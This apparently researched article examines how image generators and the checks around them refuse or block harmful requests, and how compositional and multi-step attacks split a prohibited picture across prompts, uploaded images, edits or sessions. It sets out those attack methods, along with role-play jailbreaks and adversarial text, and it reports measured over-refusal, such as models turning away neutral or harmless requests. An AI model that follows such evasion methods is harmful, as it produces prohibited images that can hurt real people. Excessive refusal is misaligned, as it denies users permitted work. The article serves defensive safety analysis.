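# Can image generators be trained to refuse harmful requests that arrive in pieces?

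## How image generators refuse requests

An image generator is software that makes a picture from a written request, often combined with an uploaded photograph or an earlier picture. People make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Companies that run image generators prohibit some kinds of pictures, including fake sexual images of real people, recruitment material for extremist groups and instructions for making weapons. No staff could review billions of pictures, so software has to enforce these rules.

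Image generators usually refuse when a user asks outright for a prohibited picture. They refuse less reliably when the user splits up the request, either by listing parts that are each harmless or by asking for a series of small edits to an innocent picture. Can further training make a generator refuse however the user divides the request, or are checks outside the model also needed?

Suppose a company forbids only pictures of a cat inside a birdcage. It allows cats, birdcages, and a cat asleep next to a birdcage. Typing "a cat in a birdcage" plainly asks for the forbidden picture, but a user who asks for a birdcage, and later for a cat in the middle of the scene, may get the same picture even though neither message describes it. The rule forbids a relation between two permitted objects, as many real rules do. For example, a faked news photograph can consist of a politician and a ballot box,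 neither of them objectionable alone.

### How a request becomes a picture

Most image generators belong to one of two families, and OpenAI has used both. Its DALL·E 3, from 2023, was a diffusion model, while the image generation that the company added to ChatGPT in March 2025 was autoregressive, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks and safeguards.)

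A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a captioned picture, and a neural network estimates that noise. After a very large number of examples, with noise levels ranging from light speckle to pure static, the network can do this fairly well. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure static, estimates the noise, removes some of it, and repeats, typically for a few dozen steps. Large shapes form before fine texture. Many systems run this process on a compressed version of the picture and expand the result to full size at the end.

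The words enter through a text encoder, a network that converts the prompt into lists of numbers. The noise-estimating network receives those numbers at every step, so that its estimate for "a cat in a birdcage" differs from its estimate for "a bowl of pears". Designers usually strengthen the effect with a method called guidance. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

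estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

With w equal to 1, the system uses only the estimate that takes the prompt into account. Larger values make the picture follow the wording more closely but reduce variety. If the training pictures included cats and cages, the prompt steers the static towards a picture of a caged cat. The procedure has no separate step for checking the request against a rule or refusing it.

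An autoregressive model makes a picture much as a language model writes a sentence. Usually, a separate network first learns to represent small regions of a picture as tokens, which are entries in a fixed list. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the picture is complete. A decoder then turns the tokens into pixels. In OpenAI's models before GPT Image 2, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels took 272 tokens at low quality and 4,160 at high quality, according to the company's developer guide, *Image generation*. No single token depicts a cat or a cage, and the forbidden relation between them exists only across hundreds of tokens.

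Text and images can both be represented as tokens, so a single network, called a unified multimodal model, can read and produce both. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on online images and text together, and OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* describes a model that can use the conversation and uploaded images when it makes a new one. Other designs use a language model to plan the image and a diffusion model to render it.

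Whichever family of image model is used, the user of a chat product normally talks to a chat model first. If the chat model determines that the conversation calls for a picture, it rewrites the request and passes it to the image model, which produces the picture. A second page of OpenAI's developer documentation, also titled *Image generation*, gives the example of a user who asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The chat model's version puts the scarf on the otter, describes both animals as "cute and friendly", and specifies a warm style, although the user had not said which animal wore the scarf or mentioned a mood.

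The same hand-off applies to edits. In the next message of OpenAI's example, the user writes only "Now make it look realistic", and the system has to work out that "it" means the picture of the cat and the otter. The message doesn't describe what is in the picture, so a check that received only that message would have almost nothing to judge.

OpenAI lets developers generate images through a chat model, which calls the image tool during a conversation, or by sending prompts from their own program directly to the image model. A safeguard that relies on the chat model to refuse harmful requests doesn't cover prompts sent directly to the image model.

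### Five places where a request can stop

Suppose the company with the birdcage rule has built its service along the lines OpenAI has published. A user uploads a photograph of a pet cat and asks for a picture of it sitting in a brass birdcage.

OpenAI describes its chat model as a first line of defence, which can decline to start the image tool because of its refusal training. Refusal training uses examples or rewards to teach a model to decline prohibited requests. If a user asks for a caged cat, the chat model might say that it cannot make the picture, or it might offer the cat on a cushion beside the cage. It can also change the request without telling the user, since it writes the prompt that the image model receives. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* explains that when the company offered DALL·E 3 to its cloud customers, the default rewriting contained "safety enhancements" that steered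 requests away from public figures, studio-owned characters and several kinds of harmful content. A user of such a service could ask for a caged cat, receive a cat on a cushion, and assume the model had made a mistake. The user could find the change by reading the rewritten prompt, which Microsoft returned with the picture.

If the chat model passes the request on, a prompt check examines the wording. OpenAI's *DALL E 3 System Card* reports that in the 2023 system, classifiers (models that sort input into categories, here acceptable and unacceptable) screened the messages between ChatGPT and its users, and that OpenAI also kept lists of prohibited words. A word list enforces the birdcage rule poorly. To block the forbidden picture, it would have to block every prompt containing both "cat" and "birdcage", including the one for the permitted cat on the table, and it would still miss "kitten"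 and "aviary". OpenAI has since moved to checks that consider meaning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes safety classifiers that examine each request before it goes to the image model. In the next version, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), policy checks based on language models do this instead. What OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, which takes in both text and images and is trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, then checks everything about to be sent to the image tool.

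The uploaded photograph needs its own check, because a picture can supply what the words leave out. The user could have also uploaded a photograph of the cage and written "put him in there". In the 2025 system, OpenAI compared every upload with a database of known child abuse images and ran a classifier to determine whether it showed a realistic-looking adult, a realistic-looking child, or no realistic-looking person. The company did not allow edits to photographs of children at launch, and it tuned the classifier to answer "child" in doubtful cases, accepting that some young-looking adults would be classified as children. Such a classifier looks only at the upload, which is enough to enforce a rule about who appears in the photograph. It can't enforce the birdcage rule, because neither the photograph of the cat nor the one of the cage breaks that rule by itself. By the time of Images 2.5,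 OpenAI had added a check for harmful edits that analyzed the uploaded images and the prompt together, as a check for the birdcage rule would have to do.

The next safeguard is the image model's own trained behaviour. Developers can shape this before training begins by choosing the training data. OpenAI, for example, uses safety classifiers to filter out explicit and otherwise harmful material, and a model that has seen few examples of something tends to draw it badly. Filtering helps less with the birdcage, because the company wants its model to draw both cats and cages well, and a model that can do so may be able to combine them without having seen examples. Developers can also train the model later to draw something other than what the prompt describes. This is partly how the thinking mode of Images 2.0 works, in which the system reasons and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained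 it to turn prohibited requests into safe ones. The result is called a safe completion, which meets the acceptable part of a request and leaves out the prohibited part. Here it might show the user's own cat beside a brass cage with its door open. The boundary between chat model and image model is hard to place in a system that reasons before it draws, but it is clear in a plain diffusion model, which can refuse only by drawing a different picture because it has no other kind of output.

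Last, an output check inspects the finished image before the user sees it. For the 2025 system, OpenAI combined specialised classifiers for child abuse material with a reasoning model that compared the image with its content policies. The two 2026 cards describe a similar check in the same position. Unlike the prompt check, the output check can examine the picture itself, so if the image shows a cat behind bars, it hardly matters whether the request said "cat", "kitten" or "him". However, the system has already used time and computing power to generate any image that the check rejects.

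OpenAI also reviews conversations afterward for signs of biological misuse and suspends some accounts. This may prevent a user from generating more images, but OpenAI cannot take back those the user has already saved.

### Refusal and block

Requests can be either refused or blocked at these five places. The chat model or image model refuses a request when it declines it or steers it to something safe. The separate checks on prompts, uploads and outputs block by stopping a request or withholding a finished image.

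Users can rarely tell a refusal by the model from a block by a separate check, because either way they don't get the picture they asked for. In a chat product, the chat model often writes the apology even when a separate check made the decision, so the block reads like a refusal. The difference is no clearer outside ChatGPT, since OpenAI advises developers to keep the message to end users generic in most apps.

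Developers get more information. When one of OpenAI's checks stops a request, the developer's program receives the error code "moderation_blocked", sometimes with a broad category such as harassment or violence and a note of whether the block came at the input or the output stage. Black Forest Labs, another image-generation company, likewise uses one status for a request that its moderation system flagged before processing and a different one for a flagged result. Refusals are harder to detect, because the chat model may answer in words and never call the image tool. Some of OpenAI's sample programs include a line to handle responses that arrive without an image. A silent change of subject produces no error at all. The program receives a picture marked as completed, and somebody has to look at it to notice the change.

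Developers use these terms loosely, which is a further difficulty for test designers. In the DALL·E 3 card, OpenAI wrote that a prompt flagged by a classifier "will result in a refusal". The two cards from 2026 use the label "Upstream Refusals" for policy checks that run before the image model. By the definitions above, these are all blocks. The distinction is not always sharp, because a policy check based on a language model has also been trained and may closely resemble the chat model it protects. A request is refused, rather than blocked, when the model that would do the work is the one that declines it.

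Scores can also hide the difference. In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI used a measure named "not_overrefuse" to find out how often the system turned away requests that its policies permit. It calculated the measure once for the whole system and once with only the prompt and output blocks active. The second calculation left out the chat model's refusals, so its figure for "over-refusing" reflects only blocks.

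Confusing a model's refusals with blocks by an output check makes it hard to tell whether training can solve the problem. Suppose a tester sends a hundred requests for caged cats and receives no caged cats. The refusal training may have worked very well, or it may have failed completely while an output check caught every picture. If the company then puts the same image model into another product without the check, only the protection from refusal training carries over. A company can also often replace a faulty check without changing the image model, whereas fixing faulty refusals requires more training.

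### Counting what gets through

Three measures recur in the research on these safeguards. The following example uses invented figures for the birdcage rule to define them. The company sends its system 200 test requests. Half ask, in one way or another, for a cat inside a birdcage. The other half ask for things the rule allows, such as a parrot in a cage or a cat beside one.

| What happened | 100 prohibited requests | 100 allowed requests |
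|---|---|---|
| The chat model refused | 60 | 4 |
| A check on the prompt or upload blocked the request | 15 | 3 |
| The image model drew something else | 5 | 1 |
| The output check blocked the finished image | 14 | 2 |
| The user received the requested picture | 6 | 90 |

The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that end in a prohibited output. Six of the 100 prohibited requests produced a caged cat that reached the user, so the rate is 6%. Developers have their own names for this measure. OpenAI calls the corresponding figure "Unsafe Generation Presented" in the Images 2.5 card. The "not_unsafe" score of 2025 measures the reverse, so higher is better.

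Recall is the share of prohibited images or requests that a particular check catches. The output check in the table received 20 pictures of caged cats and blocked 14, so its recall is 70%. The attack success rate is 6% because it divides the 6 missed pictures by all 100 attempts, while recall counts only the 20 forbidden pictures that reached the check. The checks on prompts and uploads caught 15 of the 40 requests that reached them, a recall of about 38%, but those 40 had already got past the chat model. The same checks might do much better on the 60 that the chat model refused. To avoid this distortion, OpenAI tested the checks for Images 2.0 on a common set. It generated images from hostile prompts, selected those that broke its policy, and checked whether the prompt check and the image check would each have caught them.

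Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a request that the rules allow. In the table, 10 of the 100 allowed requests failed, four of them at the chat model, so the over-refusal rate is 10%. A company could bring its attack success rate to zero by refusing everything, so that rate means little without the over-refusal rate.

The table also shows how much of the protection comes from the models themselves. Six images of caged cats reached the user and the output check held back another 14, so at least 20 would have got through without the separate checks. The 15 requests blocked earlier could have produced as many as 15 more, depending on how many the image model would have steered away from a caged cat. The attack success rate against the trained models alone is therefore between 20% and 35%, and a tester who saw only the 6% would greatly overestimate how well the training worked.

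The attack success rate also depends on which pictures count as successful attacks. A cat with its head through the bars is a borderline case, and judging a handful of such pictures differently could double or halve the rate. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used an automated grader and took the consensus of ten judgements on each image.

The success rate per attempt also doesn't measure how often a persistent user would succeed. Both families of image model involve chance, so the same prompt can give a different picture each time. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 46% chance of at least one caged cat. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider may notice the repetition, but the rate for a single attempt can make a system look considerably safer than it is.

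Half of the requests in the table are prohibited, a much larger share than in ordinary use. OpenAI likewise cautions that its own hostile test prompts do not represent normal traffic. If only one request in a thousand asked for a caged cat, then out of 100,000 requests the system would stop 94 prohibited ones and 9,990 allowed ones, or more than 100 allowed requests for every prohibited one. A company might therefore want looser checks in some settings, and OpenAI lets developers choose between standard filtering and a less restrictive level.

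## What compositional and multi-step attacks are

A compositional attack is an attempt to obtain a prohibited image from parts that are each acceptable alone. If the user spreads the parts over successive requests or edits, it is also a multi-step attack. Both exploit the fact that a company's rule applies to the finished image, while many of its checks examine only some of what goes into it.

A little notation makes the gap exact. Let R(x) = 1 if picture x obeys the rule and R(x) = 0 if it breaks it. Let G(p₁, …, pₙ) be the picture that the system makes from parts p₁ to pₙ, which may be words, uploaded images or edits. A part is acceptable alone if the picture it would produce by itself obeys the rule. The safeguards face a compositional problem whenever

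R(G(pᵢ)) = 1 for every part pᵢ, but R(G(p₁, …, pₙ)) = 0.

For the birdcage rule, let p₁ be "a birdcage on a table" and p₂ "a cat in the middle of the scene". By itself, p₁ produces an empty cage and p₂ produces a cat, so R is 1 for both. Given both parts, the image model may put the cat in the middle of the scene, where the cage already stands, and then R is 0. A check that judged p₁ and p₂ separately would be right about each. Making it more accurate would not help, because it needs to receive both parts together.

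*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, with visual concepts such as objects and people as the parts. It counts an attempt as successful only if the picture is unsafe and shows all the concepts. Without that condition, a model could seem safe just because it failed to draw them. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image model, avoided the unsafe result in 59% of the paper's tests, but in only 15% of those where it drew both concepts.

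Judging parts separately can also stop pictures that the rule allows. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a caged cat, which breaks the rule, and ask the system to move the cat to the sofa, which would produce an allowed picture. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), a test of image-editing services, handles such cases by rating the uploaded picture and the aim of the edit separately. It treats edits that reduce harm as ideally allowed, even when the uploaded picture is unsafe.

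What counts as a part depends on what the safeguard checks, so the same prompt can be a compositional attack on one safeguard and a plain request to another. A word list would allow "a cat in a birdcage" because each word is acceptable on its own, but a filter that checks whole messages would treat it as one unacceptable request.

### Dividing a request and disguising it

Many other attacks disguise the request but keep it in one piece. A paraphrase might ask for "a small tabby behind the bars of an aviary". In role-play, the user asks the chat model to pretend to be an illustrator with no rules, then asks for the caged cat. Attackers have also used computer searches to find text that looks like nonsense but that a text encoder converts into much the same numbers as a forbidden prompt.

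In all these cases a single message already asks for the forbidden picture, and a check that interpreted the message correctly would stop it. Zhang and colleagues excluded such disguises from their tests because they wanted to know whether ordinary descriptions were enough to cause harm.

Attackers can combine the two methods, for instance by paraphrasing one part of a divided request, but the remedies differ. Training a check on more examples can help it recognize that an aviary is much like a birdcage, but it can't help when the check receives only "put him in the middle", because those words don't show what is already in the picture.

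### Where the parts can lie

The table lists six places where the parts of a harmful request can appear and shows which of the five stopping points could receive the whole request. "If joined" means the company would have to give the check more than the one piece it was built to examine.

| Where the parts lie | Chat model | Prompt check | Upload check | Image model | Output check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
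| Within one prompt | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Prompt and reference image | yes | if joined | if joined | yes | yes |
| Several reference images | yes | if joined | if joined | yes | yes |
| Successive edits | yes | if joined | if joined | yes | yes |
| A picture and the words written in it | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Separate sessions, accounts or services | no | no | no | no | no |

The entries for the chat model assume that the user's requests pass through it, and that it reads the uploads and keeps the earlier conversation in context. The output check has a "yes" in every row but the last because it runs after the parts have been combined.

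Even a safeguard that sees the whole request or image can misjudge it. OpenAI tested the Images 2.0 prompt and output checks on the same set of rule-breaking pictures. The output check would have caught 87.3% of the pictures made in the ordinary mode, and the prompt check 77.2%. For pictures made in thinking mode, the figures were 76.9% and 47.8%. The test did not measure divided requests separately, so these results show only how much each check can miss in general.

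**Within one prompt.** A safeguard that reads the complete prompt has all the information it needs, but the difficulty is recognising that the combination is harmful. The finished picture may contain nothing that conventional filters were built to detect. When Zhang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion's safety filter on their unsafe combinations, it caught none of them, because the harm came from the relation between ordinary objects rather than from nudity or gore.

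**A harmful request can be split between a prompt and a reference image.** For example, the prompt says "put him in there" and the photograph shows a cage. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for unified multimodal models, writes this task as I + T → I, since an image and a text go in and an image comes out. OpenAI's combined analysis of uploads and prompts is a joined check, as defined in the table.

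**Between several reference images.** The model takes two images and a text prompt and produces one image (I + I + T → I). For example, a user uploads a photograph of a cat and one of a birdcage, and writes "combine these". The text names neither object, and each photograph is acceptable alone. Lee and colleagues describe their benchmark as the first to test this systematically. GPT-5 failed more often on this task than on the benchmark's other image tasks.

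A harmful request can be spread across successive edits. At step t, the model G applies the latest instruction eₜ to the previous picture xₜ₋₁, producing xₜ = G(xₜ₋₁, eₜ). In the fullest version of the task that Lee and colleagues define, the model also receives every earlier input and output.

Developers are deliberately making models better at using that history. *Edit-R2* (2026), a training method for image editors, aims to make them follow instructions that evolve over a session, including standing instructions such as making all later additions yellow. A model with this ability could also follow an early instruction to put everything added later inside the cage. A later request for a cat would then put the cat in the cage, even though the request itself is harmless.

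Edits can also be too small to judge one by one. A user could have the cage drawn around the cat one bar at a time. Nobody could say which bar turned the lines into a cage, and a check that compared each picture with the previous one would detect only another thin line. An output check that judged each picture independently would eventually be applied to a picture of a caged cat.

A picture and the words written in it can be harmless separately but harmful together. For example, a picture of a bowl of peanuts labelled "nut-free" could put someone with a nut allergy in hospital. *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested nine image models on such pairings. All nine produced unsafe pictures, at rates from around 10% to 70%, and common text and image filters failed to stop them. To catch the peanut example, an output check has to read the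 label, recognise the peanuts and compare the two.

**Across sessions, accounts or services.** A user can get the cat from one company and the cage from another, then combine them in a photo editor. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the text equivalent, called mosaic prompts. The user asks for permitted pieces in independent conversations and assembles them, which requires knowing how they fit together. Reviewers at one company may be able to link a single account's sessions, but they can't see what another company's system produced. If the user instead asks a generator to merge the pieces, that generator receives all of them, as it does when a user supplies several reference images.

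The notation describes a single finished picture, but the forbidden meaning can also be spread across several. For example, the first panel of a two-panel comic might show a cat looking at an open birdcage, and the second might show the cage under a cloth beside an empty cat bed. Neither panel shows a caged cat, but most readers would infer one. The thinking mode of Images 2.0 can make several images from one prompt, so an output check that examines each one separately could miss the forbidden meaning.

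In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could detect sets of pictures that are harmful only when viewed together, using 287 harmful sets and 287 harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught 16% of the harmful sets when given each set as one composite image. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94%, but it also flagged about a third of the harmless sets, inferring a sinister story where there was none. GPT-5.4 caught 76% of the harmful sets when it received the pictures separately, but 59% when they were combined into one image. A check therefore needs more than access to all the parts, and one that connects them too readily will refuse harmless requests.

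### Why a list of banned combinations fails

A company would struggle to close the gap by listing every combination it forbids, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of elements. Twenty elements form 190 pairs, which one person could review in an afternoon, but they form 1,048,555 combinations of two or more (2²⁰ minus the empty selection and the 20 single elements). People ask image generators for far more than 20 things, and 1,000 elements form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

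Checking only pairs of elements would miss some forbidden combinations. If a rule forbade keeping a cat, a dog and a parrot in one cage, every pair of those animals would pass the check. A third element can also make a suspicious pair acceptable. A photograph of a politician stuffing a ballot box might be mistaken for news, but a crayon drawing of the same scene would not be.

Even a complete list would have the same weakness as the word list, because it would name things but not the relation between them. It would also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new meme or cultural association can make a previously harmless combination harmful.

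A classifier that learns from examples might do better than a list, because it could learn what harmful combinations have in common. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 51 pairs of concepts and two existing image classifiers. Before training, one classifier had a recall of 21%. After training on half of the examples, it reached 91% on the other half, which contained the same pairs in different pictures. When the researchers instead split the examples by pair, so that the test contained only pairs absent from training, recall was 68%. The second classifier's recall rose from 25% to 85% on the same pairs and reached 70% on new ones.

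Both classifiers learned something general, since they performed far better after training than before. But some of the improvement came from memorizing particular pairs, which is similar to keeping a list of them, and a company cannot predict which pairs its users will think of.

### Result and intent

The word "attack" implies intent, but someone making ordinary edits can produce a forbidden image without meaning to. Suppose an illustrator working on a book about captivity starts with an empty birdcage, then adds a feather on the floor and a cat's shadow across the bars. Several versions later, the illustrator decides to put the cat inside the cage. If the generator isn't allowed to show a cat in a birdcage, the picture breaks that rule just as it would if the illustrator had planned it from the start.

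If the illustrator had stopped at the shadow, the picture would have been dark but allowed. A check that treated the steady darkening as a sign of an attack would have wrongly blocked it. The products are meant for sessions like this. OpenAI advertises Images 2.6 as giving users more control over "editing rounds".

Satire raises a different difficulty. A cartoonist who finds the birdcage rule silly might draw its author as a cat in a birdcage. Whether the company should allow the cartoon depends on whether its rule makes an exception for satire, not on how many messages the cartoonist used to ask for it. Companies may well decide against such exceptions. OpenAI lists religious satire among the categories that Images 2.5 should guard against. People also disagree about what a picture expresses. Three experts checked the pictures for Zhang and colleagues, and their agreement score was 0.73,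 where 1 is perfect. Because the definition takes R as given, people who disagree about what R should be will also disagree about what counts as an attack.

Some pictures cause harm only because of how people use them later. A realistic picture of empty supermarket shelves breaks no rule, but someone could post it with a false caption saying that a named town has run out of food. The user combines the picture and the caption after leaving the service. Since R(x) = 1, this is not a compositional attack on the image generator, and no output check could have caught it. OpenAI adds metadata and an invisible watermark to its pictures, which may help others discover that the shelves are not real. The case changes if the user asks for the caption inside the picture or mentions it in the conversation, because the service then receives both parts.

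A user's intent can also change midway. Suppose a user makes a picture of a cat beside a cage for a birthday card, and only then decides to try for the forbidden version. If we defined the attack by intent, we would have to decide whether the earlier requests, which were innocent when sent, had become part of it. Defining it by results avoids this question, because the earlier pictures were allowed and the last one is not.

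Research on language models offers a broader argument for judging results. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved its language models away from refusals based on the apparent intent of a request. In one example, the company's earlier model o3 received two requests for the same hazardous technical details. It fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Intent should be an even weaker guide when a request is divided, because every message may sound neutral. The paper still makes an exception when a user clearly states a harmful purpose, in which case the model should decline to give even information that the policy otherwise allows.

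Others have found intent useful. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that safety classifiers improved when researchers trained them to predict what the user was trying to achieve, although the tests used single prompts, not conversations whose purpose emerges gradually. Models also judge intent inconsistently. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested language models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task, and found that minor paraphrases could reverse their behaviour. OpenAI itself has trained the safety reasoning model for Images 2.5 to reason about "prompt intent" as well as content policies.

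Some rules are hard to apply without considering an image's purpose. The same poster can recruit for an extremist group or illustrate a history lesson, and it is impossible to tell which from the image alone. In such cases, it is best to treat the stated purpose as one more part of the request and give it to the check along with the picture.

Otherwise, intent works better as evidence than as part of the definition of an attack. It can help a company predict what a user will ask for next, or decide whether to suspend an account. Whether a safeguard failed depends on the picture that reached the user, so a tester can count the illustrator's caged cat as a failure even if the illustrator meant no harm.

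## Why text refusals do not carry over to images

An AI system that refuses to write something harmful may still draw it. The most detailed measurement of this gap comes from UniSAFE, which Lee and colleagues released in March 2026. In its tests, GPT-5 produced prohibited output in 5.5% to 12.7% of attempts when asked for text, depending on the task, and in 26.4% to 34.8% when asked for a picture.

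### What UniSAFE measured

Lee and colleagues began with the smallest element that makes a request break a rule. For the birdcage rule, that would be a caged cat. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to place each element in an ordinary setting, such as a sunny kitchen with a caged cat on the worktop. The result was a target description of the final image a malicious user might want.

Gemini then prepared four requests for every target picture. The text-to-image request describes the kitchen scene outright. The editing request supplies a harmless picture of the kitchen and an instruction that completes the scene. The composition request supplies two harmless pictures to combine, and the multi-turn request builds the scene in four steps. All four are for the same picture, so a difference between their success rates should come from how the request arrives rather than from its content.

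Harmful text has its own targets, each with three requests: a written one, the same words shown as a picture, and a picture with a question. Two experts reviewed every set, and a third settled disagreements. They kept 781 targets for pictures and 1,226 for text, for a total of 6,802 test cases (781 × 4 + 1,226 × 3).

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B each classified every output as harmful or not. The attack success rate is the average of their classifications.

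| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from a written request | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edited picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Picture composed from two others | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Picture edited over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Text from a written request | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Text from a picture of the request | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Text from a picture and a question | 12.7% | 36.0% |

When turning away requests for text, GPT-5 mostly refused in its own words, while Gemini mostly relied on blocks. For pictures, both systems responded to rejected requests with only an error message or nothing at all, never a written refusal. Lee and colleagues count these cases as blocks, although a picture could also be missing because the model decided not to make it.

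### How well the comparison holds

The image and text tests do not cover the same harms. Only the image targets include copyright breaches and misuse of a person's likeness, and only the text targets include scams, cyberattacks and invasions of privacy. A system that was strict about scams but lax about copyrighted cartoon characters would show a gap between its text and image results even if it handled both formats equally well.

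The wording of the requests, by contrast, makes GPT-5's gap between text and images more convincing. The text-to-image requests describe the prohibited scene openly, whereas the aim of the text requests is hidden inside an ordinary task such as summarising or translating. GPT-5 therefore did better on the requests that were harder to recognise.

Human ratings complicate the result. Three people and the three judge models rated a sample of up to 3,540 outputs on a scale from 0 for a refusal, through 1 for a harmless output, to 3 for a high-risk one. Their ratings correlate at r = 0.962, which sounds like near-perfect agreement. But the figure compares 20 averages, one for each combination of system and task, and not individual outputs. It can also stay high if the judges are consistently more lenient than people towards text, and they were. Averaging the published ratings over the picture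 tasks and the text tasks gives these figures:

| System | Judges, pictures | Judges, text | People, pictures | People, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.27 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| Qwen | 1.97 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

The judges rated all three systems' pictures as riskier than their text. When people rated them, the gap nearly closed for Gemini, disappeared for Qwen, and shrank from 0.55 to 0.34 for GPT-5.

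The Gemini and Qwen comparisons also used separate models for text and images. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew the pictures. A second benchmark, *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 models on 2,939 malicious requests and avoided this problem by using Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for both kinds of output. That model responded harmfully to about 1% of the requests for text and about 45% of the requests to edit a picture. The two sets of requests again differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

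The 1% is also far below the 36.4% that UniSAFE recorded for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One likely reason is that Peng and colleagues took some of their requests from public collections of openly harmful ones, while Lee and colleagues disguised theirs. A system's results in text therefore depend heavily on how testers word the requests, and so does any measured gap between text and images.

UniSAFE offers weaker evidence that dividing a request makes it more likely to succeed. The success rate on GPT-5 rose from 26.4% for direct requests to 34.8% for compositions, and all three judges found a rise, of between about 4 and 14 points. Gemini's rate was nearly the same for both, and the judges disagreed about whether composition raised it. Multi-turn editing raised Gemini's rate by about 10 points. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had made the harmless input pictures for these tests, and UniSAFE discarded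 any case in which it would not make one. This may have removed some of the requests most likely to trigger Gemini's safeguards.

The pattern reverses among open models, whose weights anyone can download. UniSAFE tested eight that could edit images over several turns, and attacks on all eight succeeded less often through multi-turn editing than through direct requests. For OmniGen2, the success rate fell from 55.8% to 17.4%. Lee and colleagues suspect that these models misunderstand complicated instructions and produce arbitrary images. An attack that fails this way has not been stopped by a safeguard. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that answer questions about several pictures. Some appeared safe because they did not understand the harmful request, and versions that understood better also gave more harmful answers.

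That suggests image generators become riskier as they improve, though UniSAFE gives little support for this. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.53 between image-making ability and image risk, based on four models. But the average risk figures they list for those models give a correlation of −0.28. Their rates for direct requests alone give about 0.53.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a comparison of 11 image generators. Those that followed prompts more faithfully also realised the harmful aim more fully, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Part of this correlation is built into the measures, because a picture that closely follows a harmful prompt will usually score high on harm too. Still, the result fits the point that a model without effective refusals becomes more useful to an attacker as it gets better at drawing.

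### Results on newer models

UniSAFE and the benchmark by Peng and colleagues mostly covered models from 2025. Zhu and colleagues included newer ones, such as GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Their 669 prompts asked for pictures that people could use to cause harm, such as forged records or diagrams of unsafe procedures. The 11 generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average, and GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%. The researchers did not request the same material as text, so their results do not measure how much less often image models refuse than language models do.

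*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, found that one of the same models, Nano Banana 2, also refused too much. It returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. Some of those requests were neutral, such as one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. The interactive version of Nano Banana 2 answered some prompts about race and religion with text instead of a picture. So at least one newer product sometimes declines in words, which neither commercial system did in UniSAFE. But Nano Banana 2 refused only about 3% of the harmful requests from Zhu and colleagues. Although the two sets of prompts are not directly comparable, the model seems to react more to sensitive topics than to harm.

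OpenAI's own tests help distinguish what the image model produces from what the checks around it catch. OpenAI sent 3,112 hostile prompts to the ordinary mode of Images 2.0, and 685 of the resulting pictures (22.0%) broke its policy. The prompt and output checks together would have caught all but 27 of them. On a later OpenAI test set, the larger version of Images 2.5 showed the user an unsafe picture for 1.09% of hostile prompts, against 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant.

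Blocks stopped 89.1% of the hostile prompts about sexual content sent to Images 2.5, and only 10.4% resulted in a safe picture. Some of those blocks may have come before the image model drew anything. Either way, the image model's own behaviour provided little of the protection users saw.

### How language models learn to refuse

Developers teach a language model to refuse in two main ways, often one after the other. In supervised training, they collect requests together with the responses they want, including refusals of prohibited requests. The training program then adjusts the model to make each desired response more likely. It minimises

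loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request and yₜ is the token at position t of the desired response. If the response begins "I can't help with that", the program raises the probability of "I" after the request, then of "can't" after "I", and so on.

In reward training, the model writes its own responses and a grader scores them. The grader may be a second model that has learned people's preferences or a model that applies written rules. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the grader scores harmful answers low and refusals high, the model learns to refuse without being given the exact words.

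Both methods change which words the model is likely to produce in response to a request. Neither creates a list of rules that other parts of the system can use. Three older studies of language models explain many of the consequences.

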